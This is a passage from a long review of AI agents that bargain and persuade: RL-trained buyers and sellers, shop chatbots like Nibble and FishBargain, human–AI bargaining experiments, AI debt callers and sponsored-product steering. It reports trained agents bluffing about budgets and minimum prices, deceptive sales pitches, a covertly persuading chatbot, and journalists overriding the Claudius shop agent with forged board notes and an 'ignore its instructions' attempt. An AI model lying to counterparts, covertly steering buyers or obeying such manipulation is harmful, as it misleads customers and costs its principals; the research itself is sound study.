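Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to bargain as a buyer. The buyer and seller were both copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, but the researchers trained only the buyer. The two models bargained over 802 Amazon products, for up to six rounds each, and the researchers kept another 128 products for testing.

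If the two sides agree on a price, the reward is

*R* = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

The reward is the buyer's surplus share. A customer's agent trained this way would earn 0.5 for buying the laptop at $750 and 1 for buying it at $600, the price at which the shop gains nothing. In some of the practice bargains, the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget. The formula then divides by the size of the gap, so any deal earns a negative reward, down to −1. Walking away or running out of rounds earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the bargain ends at once with a reward of −1. The software also blocked any seller reply that went below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes.

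At each turn, the buyer wrote reasoning that the seller couldn't see, then a message, then a formal move such as an offer of $35. In each training step, it bargained eight times over each of 64 products, which came to about 30,000 bargains over 60 steps. The algorithm compared the eight results for each product and made the reasoning, messages and offers from the better ones more likely.

Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. The untrained buyer tended to open close to its budget. In the first 12 steps it learned to open far lower, and it paid less in the deals it made. Between steps 12 and 20 it pushed too hard for low prices. The seller kept refusing, conversations grew longer, and the proportion that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. The average reward stalled because failed deals, which earned zero, offset the high rewards from a few very cheap purchases.

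Between steps 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals again. From step 30 onwards, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

The researchers call this last phase "advanced persuasion". Part of their evidence is that conversations grew longer, which they take to mean that the buyer was talking the seller down. But in their appendix, they look separately at bargains in which a deal was possible and describe the length as settling at a lower level in the final phase. They also did not count or classify the buyer's arguments. A very low opening offer clearly no longer ended the talks, but the reason for this is much less clear.

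Training penalized the buyer for exceeding its budget but not for making false statements. The budget penalty worked almost immediately. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in 10% of test bargains, and the trained buyer did so in 0.1%.

The table compares the trained buyer with its untrained version and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, on the 128 test products. All the sellers were models too.

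| Buyer | Seller | Average reward | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | Qwen, as in training | 0.77 | 92% |
| Untrained Qwen | Qwen, as in training | 0.01 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen, as in training | 0.40 | 92% |
| Trained Qwen | GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 91% |

The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed with the familiar seller, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. If the laptop shop's agent bargained like that seller, the trained buyer would pay about $648 and GPT-5.4 about $769.

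### The buyer that could "go no higher"

Liu and colleagues present two conversations about the same bottle of cologne, listed at $70. The buyer could spend up to $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and truthfully said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer got none of the surplus.

The trained buyer opened at $10 and wrote that it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30 and added, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

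The buyer had a budget of $56, so it could have gone $26 higher. In its private reasoning from the same turn, it noted that $35 would still be within budget and called the $30 offer a "strong pressure point". Its statement to the seller is a bluff of the kind that Carson excuses and Sherwood condemns. The statement also counts as deception under the definition given earlier, because the buyer was not acting as though $30 were its limit.

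Training doesn't explain all of the bluffing. The seller had no bargaining training, yet the $30 it claimed as its floor was almost $7 above its cost. The trained buyer's remark about a tight budget comes nearly word for word from an example in its instructions. But the untrained buyer had the same instructions and disclosed its real limit, so in this pair of conversations, at least, training replaced a true statement about the budget with a false one.

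The opening offer probably lowered the price more than the false limit did. The seller asked for $60 when the buyer opened at $50, but immediately came down to $30 when the buyer opened at $10, having heard no argument except that money was tight. The final bluff then moved the seller from $35 to $30. The seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had "capped" its offer, so the bluff may have helped to close the deal. But an agent could get most of this discount just by opening with a very low offer.

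### Persuasion or the weaknesses of one model

The seller had an obvious weakness, because it would halve its price when someone offered $10, and the buyer had thousands of chances to find it. The test against a GPT-5.4 seller gives some idea of how much the buyer learned about bargaining in general. The buyer had never bargained with this seller, but it still earned more than twice the reward of a GPT-5.4 buyer. Both buyers' rewards fell by almost half compared with the familiar seller, which suggests that the new seller was simply tougher.

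With the new seller, the trained buyer failed to close 25% of deals, up from 8%, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's failure rate hardly changed. The trained buyer seems to have learned how far it could push one model, and then pushed a different model just as hard.

The buyer's share of the surplus in this test is unclear because Liu and colleagues report 0.408 both as the average reward, which counts failed deals as zero, and as the average share in completed deals. Both can't be right, since a quarter of the deals failed. If 0.408 is the average reward, the buyer took about 54% of the surplus in completed deals. If it is the share in completed deals, the average reward was only about 0.31. The trained buyer is ahead of GPT-5.4 in either case.

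The researchers also tested the buyer against sellers that begged, insulted or refused to budge. All of these sellers were the familiar Qwen model with a paragraph added to its instructions, so the tests provide little evidence of how the buyer would do against new opponents. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer earned 0.70 on average, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. The researchers present this as a strength, and it is one if the pleading is an act. But a shop's agent with similar training might respond the same way to a customer who really is short of money.

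On this evidence, the buyer learned an approach to making offers that works on more than one language model. It is unclear whether its wording also helps, because the researchers don't report a test of the same offers with neutral messages. The prices it offers plausibly matter more than the wording, since well-informed models in an experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues conceded towards an opponent's ambitious anchor.

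### A seller with several buyers

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, by several of the same researchers, trains the seller instead, a role closer to that of a shop dealing with customers. The seller has one item and three buyers, each in a separate chat. It may send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it has to choose how to divide them. The buyers are copies of the bargainer that Liu and colleagues trained. One can pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%. All three must open at 25–30% of the list price, so their first offers don't reveal who can pay the most.

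The reward for a sale is

*R* = (price − cost) / (list price − cost)

with a maximum of 1. No sale earns 0, and going below cost or breaking the rules of the format earns −1. Selling the laptop for $750 would earn 0.375 and selling it for $850 would earn 0.625. Like the price-gap reward, this formula leaves out what the customer would be willing to pay. Unlike the combined reward of the Integrative Negotiation Agent, it gives no credit for a sale at cost, so the seller has as much reason to hold out as it would under a reward for profit.

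The seller first learned not to lose money. Within 12 training steps, the share of bargains in which it went below cost fell from about 25% to under 1%. By step 30 it was closing more deals, but at prices barely above cost. Between steps 30 and 72, its average take in completed deals rose from about 15% to 68% of the margin between cost and list price. Over the same steps, the share of sales that went to the buyer with the highest budget rose from 56% to 97%, because only a buyer with a large budget could pay the higher prices.

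On products it had not seen in training, the seller earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It made a sale in 83% of cases, and GPT-5.1 did in 68%. The buyer with the highest budget got the product in 99.5% of the trained seller's sales, compared with 38% of GPT-5.1's. The trained seller contacted fewer buyers, an average of 2.5 out of three compared with 2.9 for GPT-5.1, but made better use of their replies.

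A sample conversation about a stroller organiser shows how it did this. The list price was $34.99 and the seller's cost was $18.75. The seller told each buyer in turn that it couldn't accept less than the list price. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18, another repeated its offer of $9.95, and the third went from $9.28 to $10. The seller returned to the buyer that had raised its offer most and refused again. That buyer then offered $32.50, and the seller accepted. Since the buyer's budget was $38.37, the seller got 70% of the surplus.

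The flat refusal is both an anchor and a test of who can pay more. A customer who responds with a much better offer reveals something about their budget without mentioning it.

The seller also made false claims when it refused offers. It told one buyer that $34.99 was its "minimum" and the "fair market value", then sold to another for $32.50 two messages later. The untrained seller bluffed too, giving $20 as its minimum and then accepting $19. But the trained seller gave all three buyers the same false minimum, which was $16.24 above its cost, compared with $1.25 for the untrained seller. The seller was instructed to maximise its reward and given the formula, but was not asked to be honest. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, and two conversations are too few to establish it.

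The comparison with a shop is limited because the seller has only one item. One of the disappointed buyers could have paid $25.83, well above cost, and a shopkeeper with more in stock would have wanted that sale too. A seller with a single item is more like someone selling things from their garage on Facebook Marketplace.

In a second test, the seller faced five buyers, all still versions of the same trained model, who could open the bargaining as they liked and whose budgets varied more freely. The trained seller again earned the highest average reward, 0.54 compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1. But it made a sale in only 71% of cases and earned no profit in the rest, while GPT-5.1 made a sale in 95%. The researchers describe the trained seller's lower sale rate as selectivity.

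### Training on sales and deceptive claims

Neither of these bargaining studies measured deception, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did, in a simpler setting with no haggling. El and Zou trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, who each read two pitches and chose which product to buy. One training method taught the seller to imitate the pitch that most of the customers preferred, and the other also taught it to predict their comments. El and Zou instructed the seller to stay true to the product description.

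In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures don't belong together because they come from different training methods. The sales figure is the trained model's lead in head-to-head contests with its untrained version, which it won about 56% of the time. The deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand.

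The table shows all eight comparisons, including those from a repeat of the experiment in which the simulated customers had an age, income and education instead of a life story.

| Model | Simulated customers | Training method | Win rate above 50%, in points | Deceptive pitches before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Characters | Imitation | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Llama | Characters | With comments | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
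| Qwen | Characters | Imitation | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Qwen | Characters | With comments | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | Imitation | 8.8 | 2.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | With comments | 7.1 | 2.4% → 3.6% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | Imitation | 4.0 | 1.2% → 1.3% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | With comments | 7.8 | 1.2% → 1.2% |

The 14% rise is hard to tell from noise. A judge model, GPT-4o, checked the pitches three times. In two of those rounds it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. When El and Zou compared the judge with human annotators, it agreed with them on 18 of 20 sales pitches. A judge with that error rate can't reliably detect a change of 0.3 percentage points.

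Training for sales probably does encourage some false claims, even in a model instructed to be accurate. Other results in the table are better evidence of this. The rate of deceptive pitches rose at least slightly in all eight comparisons. It rose by about half for Llama trained with comments on demographic profiles, and every round of judging after that training gave a higher rate than any round before it. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentions silicone.

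However, larger sales gains did not consistently come with larger increases in deception. Qwen's sales barely rose in the case where its deception increased most, and its largest sales gain came with almost no increase in deception.

El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. Thirty-eight participants compared its pitches with those of the untrained version and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This is almost the same as its win rate with simulated customers, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. However, the participants did not buy anything, and El and Zou did not check whether people preferred the deceptive pitches in particular.

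### What would have to hold for people

The people in these studies divided books and hats or chose between two advertisements, but none of them haggled over a price. All the evidence on price bargaining by agents trained on profit comes from models bargaining with other models, and most of it comes from a single model family.

The multi-buyer seller's results would carry over to a shop only if customers moved as far towards an extreme asking price as the model buyers did and stayed in the conversation after a flat refusal. Anchors would plausibly work, since opening figures influence human bargainers as well. It is less certain that people would stay, because the laptop's customer can buy it across the road for $900, while the model buyers had no other shop to go to. Chawla and colleagues found that many conversations with an uncompromising agent ended without a deal, even though this left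 the person with no points.

A company could close this gap by training its agent on conversations with its own customers, so that the agent learns what they will tolerate. Judging by the experiment with the stubborn practice partner, this might make the agent more willing to compromise, because customers who leave bring in no profit. It would do less to make the agent honest, because the agent would still be rewarded for lying about its minimum price if customers believed it.

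## People bargaining with shop chatbots and AI callers

Companies already use software to haggle with real customers, but the systems they describe in public are very different from the agents trained to make a profit. Two of the best documented are Nibble, a British start-up's chatbot for online shops, and FishBargain, which Alibaba built for people selling second-hand goods. Both calculate their counteroffers outside the language model, and neither company mentions reinforcement learning in its description.

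### Nibble and the merchant's discount limit

A shopper on a site that uses the Nibble chatbot may see a button under "Add To Cart" that offers to negotiate the price. According to RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?* (2023), pressing it opens a chat in which the shopper can earn a discount or free shipping, for example by buying within a set time or adding a second item. Nibble's guide for merchants explains how they set rules in advance for when the chatbot appears, which products it covers and what discount it offers. New accounts come with one rule for the whole store, with a discount threshold and the goal of raising conversion, the proportion of visitors who buy.

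A language model helps word the chatbot's messages but apparently does not influence the price. A forum post by Atanaschev (2024), in *Nibble Technology*, reproduces text that seems to come from the company and states that the model has "no knowledge or involvement in the actual negotiation", which algorithms and prewritten messages handle. The chatbot's listing on BigCommerce, a platform for online shops, also describes a hybrid in which generative AI writes "empathetic" replies while the company keeps control of the negotiation. According to the listing, the software also adapts its responses to how the shopper behaves.

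In July 2024, George McGowan, a London software engineer, used the chatbot to buy a mattress from the retailer Eve Sleep. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he first told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell the mattress for £500. It refused, and they settled on £870, down from £940. Another shopper haggled much harder and got the price down to £862. The discounts, about 7% and 8%, are so close that the merchant's limit probably mattered more than the shoppers' skill, though two cases can't establish this. Other people also tried to trick the chatbot, but Nibble's co-founder Jamie Ettedgui said none succeeded.

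A discount limit also narrows the range in which the customer can bargain. Suppose the laptop shop lets its chatbot take up to 15% off the $1,000 list price. No customer can pay less than $850, although the shop would rather sell at $650 than lose the sale. The customer who would pay up to $900 can get at most $50 of the $300 surplus. If the chatbot writes that it can't go below $850, the statement is true of the program but misleading, because the shop would accept less.

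Nibble's income depends more on closing sales than on high prices. The company takes 2% of each sale, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so it would earn $17 on a laptop at $850, $18 at $900 and nothing if the customer left. Ettedgui recommends the chatbot for clearing stock and for expensive items, as an alternative to giving every shopper the same discount. #paid's *Nibble brings an AI-powered negotiator bot to eCommerce* lists personalised pricing "at scale" among the benefits the company advertises.

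The figures for Nibble's success come from the company itself. In 2024 it told Fortune that it had sold its technology to more than 200 sellers. The page for its WordPress plugin, *Nibble Make an Offer App*, claims that haggling more than doubles conversion rates. But shoppers who press a button to haggle are probably keener to buy than those who ignore it, so a fair test would show the button to a random half of visitors. A higher conversion rate also doesn't measure how the deals divided the surplus.

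Nibble was still on sale in 2026. Its clients include companies that sell furniture, resale goods and supplies to other businesses, according to Adobe Commerce Marketplace's *Nibble* page, and MediaCat UK reported its launch on the fashion site ASOS. Its reach among small shops looks modest. The version for Shopify, a popular shop-building service, was updated in June 2026 but had only 17 merchant reviews, according to EcomScout. The WordPress plugin may no longer be maintained, according to its WordPress page.

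### FishBargain and the second-hand seller

On Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, many sellers are individuals who aren't always available when a buyer writes and who haggle badly. In *FishBargain*, Kong, Han and colleagues (2025) present an agent that replies on the seller's behalf and aims for "the highest possible price". They report that thousands of sellers tested it.

The agent handles each message from a buyer in three steps. First, a language model works out what the buyer is offering, including relative offers such as 20% off. The model then considers what the buyer might do next and chooses an action, such as proposing a price, refusing to go lower or accepting. Finally, it writes the reply. If the reply needs a new price, a formula draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's minimum price.

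The software also picks one of seven "language skills" at random for each reply. One, "Create Urgency", reminds the buyer that the product may sell out or its price may rise. Another offers extras such as gifts or free shipping. The published method includes no check on whether anyone else wants the item or whether the seller has agreed to pay the postage. The agent can therefore warn that a used bicycle may sell soon without knowing of another buyer, though the warning will often be true because there is only one bicycle.

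Kong and colleagues tested each component separately and had GPT-4o judge whether a deal was made and at what price. They do not say whether the buyers were people or models. The last column below shows where the price fell between the seller's bottom price (0%) and list price (100%). The researchers write that a higher figure is better for the buyer, but under their formula a higher figure means the buyer paid more.

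| Version | Deals closed | Price, from bottom to list |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price tracking only | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| With chosen actions only | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| With language skills only | 59.6% | 9.6% |
| With anticipation of the buyer only | 60.8% | 11.7% |
| Full agent | 69.3% | 15.4% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from keeping track of the buyer's offers. The language skills help a little on their own, but the full agent that includes them does barely better than the version that only tracks prices. This fits the evidence from profit-trained agents, where the offers seemed to matter more than the words.

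The full agent also gave away most of its bargaining range, which shows that an agent can aim for the highest possible price and still be poor at getting it. If the laptop's seller had a bottom price of $600 and a list price of $1,000, a price 15.4% of the way up that range would be about $662, and a customer with a $900 maximum would get 79% of the surplus. If the average counts failed talks as zero, the typical completed deal would be nearer $689, and the customer would still get 70%.

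One reason may be that such agents often misread what buyers want. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the FishBargain paper by several of the same authors, tested nine models on 3,014 bargaining conversations. A language model wrote the buyers' messages, following patterns from 10,000 real marketplace conversations, and the tested models picked the buyer's intent from 20 options. GPT-5 was right in 51% to 57% of its answers. The models did well on clear questions, such as whether a product was genuine, and badly on rarer or vaguer ones. Some of the intent categories overlap, so some of the errors may come from the labels rather than the models.

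FishBargain appears to still be in use. The July 2026 version of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists it as an example of agents that bargain for individual sellers, though it relies on the 2025 paper for this. The 2025 paper gives no sales figures from Xianyu, so it's unclear whether real buyers paid more or less than they would have with a human seller.

### Offers to a person and offers to a machine

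Researchers can measure in a laboratory what these companies do not publish. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Osaka in which 78 people, mostly students, bargained over 100 points worth 40 yen each. One group of 26 bargained with each other, and two groups of 26 bargained with GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task. The participants knew whether they faced a person or an AI. They played ten rounds, with roles assigned at random, and one round determined their pay.

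In each round, the first player proposed a division. The second player could accept it or reject it and make a counterproposal. The first player could then accept that or reject it and make a final offer. Each new stage multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4, and both got nothing if the final offer was rejected.

Hardly anyone offered as little as 16 points, which is what a first player would offer if they cared only about money and expected the same of the other side. Such a player could keep practically all 100 points in the last stage. They would therefore want 60 at the second stage, because 60 points then are worth as much as 100 one stage later. That would leave the second player 40 points, which are worth as much to them as 16 points at the first stage.

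| Counterparty | Person's average opening offer | Offers below 50 that people accepted | Person's points when moving first | Person's points when moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% | 51.4 | 38.0 |
| AI | 38.2 | 86.0% | 56.3 | 36.7 |
| AI whose earnings could go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% | 55.7 | 40.2 |

People were less generous to the AI than to each other. They proposed an even split to another person in 27 of 130 rounds, but to the AI in 9 of 130. But when the AI made the offers, they accepted about 86% of its unequal ones, almost the same rate as for unequal offers from people.

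The people who refused gave up points on principle. The AI offered 40 points almost every time. Someone who rejected 40 points and then won all 100 at the next stage would have ended up with a payoff of 40, the same as the offer they had turned down, and in practice they had to leave something for the other side. Whenever any of the 18 people in the second group rejected the AI's opening offer, they gave up points in this way, even though the AI's points were of no use to anyone.

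In the third group, each participant had an even chance of being paid according to what an AI in the same role had earned against somebody else. Generosity to the AI could therefore help another participant. Fu and colleagues did not tell people this explicitly, but most understood the payment rule. Acceptance of unequal offers rose to 97.6%, while the average offer people made to the AI hardly changed.

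A shop's agent always bargains for someone's benefit, whether that is the shop's owners or a student selling a bicycle on Xianyu. The experiment suggests that customers will accept a worse deal when they think about those people, which gives a seller a reason to mention them. A customer may reasonably take into account that the seller is a student short of money if that is true, but an agent that invents the student is exploiting the customer's decency.

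Averaged over both roles, people earned 44.7 points against each other and 46.5 against the AI, or 47.9 when its earnings could go to a person. Part of the difference arose because talks failed in 8.5% of rounds between people but in at most 1.9% of rounds with the AI. This AI didn't leave people worse off on average, but it wasn't trained to maximise profit. It also nearly always offered 40, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an AI that offers 20.

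With practice, people may become more tolerant of an AI's unequal offers. In the last five rounds, participants were more likely to accept an unequal offer from the AI than from a person. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that people learn to see a low offer from another person as deliberate and blame a machine less. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI agent could make low offers to regular customers with less risk of offending them than a salesperson could.

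### How purchases from an AI divide the surplus

The Osaka players divided points rather than buying anything. Among the other experiments that Fu and colleagues review, the one by Chen and Huang (2026) is closest to a purchase. People acting as retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. In most conditions the results resembled earlier bargaining between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices and more of the surplus in one setting, where the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Free conversation may have protected the human buyers, perhaps because it let them explain why a price was too high. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* adds that the AI suppliers in that experiment behaved stably only when given instructions about their minimum profit.

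Consumers have less practice at bargaining than retailers and usually less information, which could make an AI's offers more influential. In scenario experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), which Fu and colleagues summarise, people moved their counteroffers less when they thought they were negotiating with an algorithm rather than a person. They believed the algorithm's prices were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people with lower socioeconomic status. A customer who mistakes a sales agent's opening price for an objective valuation has little reason to haggle, even when the agent is only following a merchant's discount rule.

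Other experiments suggest the opposite. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many people would give up money to bargain with a human instead of an autonomous AI. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) gave people repeated take-it-or-leave-it offers and found that they rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. The Osaka experiment did not find this difference. These conflicting findings make it risky to predict a shop's results from a general rule about how people feel about machines.

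None of these experiments measures how ordinary consumers and AI sellers split the surplus when the consumers spend their own money. In a laboratory, researchers could set both sides' limits by paying participants according to an assigned value for the product, but in a real shop they would have to estimate what customers were willing to pay, for instance by varying prices at random.

Studying people and models separately also doesn't show which side would gain more if they bargained with each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and several models play the same trading game, but people played only with people and models only with copies of themselves. In one version of the game, the people achieved 59% of the possible gains and the models 62%, but they bargained differently. The people made proposals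 in line with fairness norms, which others often rejected, while GPT-4o made cautious, concessionary proposals that its copies usually accepted.

### Promises to an AI debt collector

A person can also agree to something and then not do it. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls from a large Chinese consumer lender to borrowers who had missed a payment. The amount overdue was largely fixed at this stage, so borrowers could bargain over little except when to pay. The AI callers followed scripts and spoke in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. They usually asked for payment within two hours and gave borrowers who wanted longer until the end of the day.

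Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of its larger cases in which a borrower had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers handled a random half of these from the start. AI callers handled the other half for the first four days of calls, and then humans took over. The two groups were otherwise alike, so the difference in repayment shows the effect of starting with an AI.

| Days since the payment was due | Shortfall for the group that began with AI, as a share of the overdue amount |
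|---|---|
| 2 (first day of calls) | 9 percentage points |
| 5 (last day of AI calls) | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

The AI callers collected a third less than the human callers on the first day and about a quarter less over the four days. Most of the gap closed once people took over, but a small part never closed. Borrowers first called by an AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. To see whether any weak start has this effect, the researchers looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced employee. These borrowers also paid less at first but caught up within days, or somewhat later if they were called by the newest employees. Those callers were still far more effective than the AI, so the lasting harm may come from a very weak start rather than from the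 use of AI itself.

Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below and just above 300 yuan, about $42. The lender left nearly all debts up to that amount to its AI callers and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day. The AI callers' shortfall was 9 percentage points after a month and about 5 after a year.

Promises seem to be an important part of the explanation. In the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by an AI promised to pay, 21 percentage points fewer than among those called by a human. Borrowers who promised an AI were also 20 percentage points less likely to pay by the end of that day than those who promised a human, even though the human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day.

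Some of the promises counted as broken were never made. A research assistant read 100 calls that the AI had labelled as containing a promise and found that only 84 did. If the other 16 borrowers paid at the same rate as people who had promised nothing, this error would account for only two or three of the 20 points. Borrowers also chose whether to promise, so those who promised an AI may have differed from those who promised a person. Still, the most likely explanation is the one Choi and colleagues favour, that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong.

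Human callers had other advantages, not all of which came from better persuasion. They called more often on the first day, though the time between calls explains less than two points of that day's gap. Their conversations were longer and more varied. They also put more pressure on borrowers by phoning their "emergency contacts", who were usually parents or colleagues. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before the fifth day. The AI's shortfall through day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points afterwards, so borrowers' embarrassment about these calls probably explains some of the human callers' advantage.

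These callers date from 2021 and 2022, and a current language model would hold a much better conversation. It might not get more binding promises, though, if the weakness comes from borrowers knowing they are speaking to a machine. In an earlier trial that Choi and colleagues cite, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but not when they began calls by disclosing that they were machines. A shop can avoid the problem simply by taking payment as soon as the customer agrees. Putting a time limit on a haggled discount has much the same effect.

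### Customers who exploit the agent

Customers can bluff and deceive too, and an AI shopkeeper may be easier to fool than a human one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts the results, which the Journal reported in December 2025. Nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent through a chat channel, and they twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero. They first convinced it to embrace its "communist roots", and later showed it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended its AI supervisor's authority. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

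The journalists were trying to break the system, and the stakes were low, so the losses don't predict what ordinary shoppers would do. But they show what can go wrong when the same model reads customers' messages and sets the prices. A good enough story could change the agent's reservation price, and the supervisor offered little protection because customers could attack its authority in the same conversation. McGowan's attempt to get a £500 mattress failed because, if the company's description is accurate, nothing a shopper types can alter the merchant's limit.

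FishBargain's published design falls between the two. The formula that generates its counteroffers uses the seller's bottom price, but the language model determines when to accept a buyer's offer. Kong and colleagues describe no separate check that an accepted offer is above the bottom price, so a buyer who got the model to treat a lower price as already agreed might get that price. Such mistakes can bind the seller. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had offered without authority.

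An agent can also lose money by conceding too readily, even when no one tricks it. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to concede more than human negotiators in simulated debt talks, and proposed adding separate modules to plan and judge the models' decisions.

Persistence may work as well as deception now that customers can automate it. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* reported that a shop had asked customers to stop repeatedly using Alibaba's Qwen assistant to haggle for discounts. The shop complained that the requests were overloading its customer service agents, while customers reported saving money. A shop that gives in to the tenth request has been relying on human shoppers to tire of asking before then.

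Shops can deal with much of this by enforcing a minimum price in ordinary software, outside the conversation, but that protects only the seller. The laptop shop's program could refuse every sale below $600 and still persuade a customer to pay more than the $900 that a shop across the road charges for the same machine.

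## Experiments on AI persuasion of buyers

The shop's agent could sell the laptop for more than $900 only by making the customer misjudge the offer across the road. Several teams have studied AI persuasion of buyers by randomly assigning people to chatbots with or without a hidden aim and recording which product or investment they chose. In the main experiments, all the buyers were people, and none could haggle over the price.

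### Steering shoppers to a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary shopping. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

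Some readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, while another had instructions to persuade people to choose them. A third version added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and a fourth had instructions to hide its persuasion.

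The detection score in the table is the share of books a reader named as promoted that were actually promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
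| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. Replacing the search page with a chatbot added about four points, which could be due to chance, and the instruction added another 34. Only 22% of the people who talked with the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias, though those who did could usually name the right books.

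The experiment is less conclusive about labels than about persuasion. The 5.7-point drop with labels is not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on a separately recruited group of participants.

It is also unclear whether the steering hurt anyone. After choosing, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book, and persuasion did not significantly change that share. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced readers. A simpler explanation is that most readers didn't much care which book they got, since about two thirds took the dollar even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. When the researchers revealed which books the software had promoted, the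 share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and one point in the search group.

### Choosing the worse of two funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice with a provably wrong answer. The 2,300 investors each received 100 tokens per round for six rounds and decided how many to put into an index fund every round. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 tokens per purchase and 3% of the final value.

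For someone investing *x* tokens a round, the final value is proportional to (*x* − 2) × 0.91 in the first fund and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 in the second. The first fund is therefore better at 45 tokens (39.1 versus 37.8), and the second is better at 100 (91.2 versus 89.2). The ranking switches at about 67 tokens and doesn't depend on how the index performs.

The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had access to the fees and the amount each person was investing. Its instructions were to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, but included no arguments or tactics. Other investors got advice from a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

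| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

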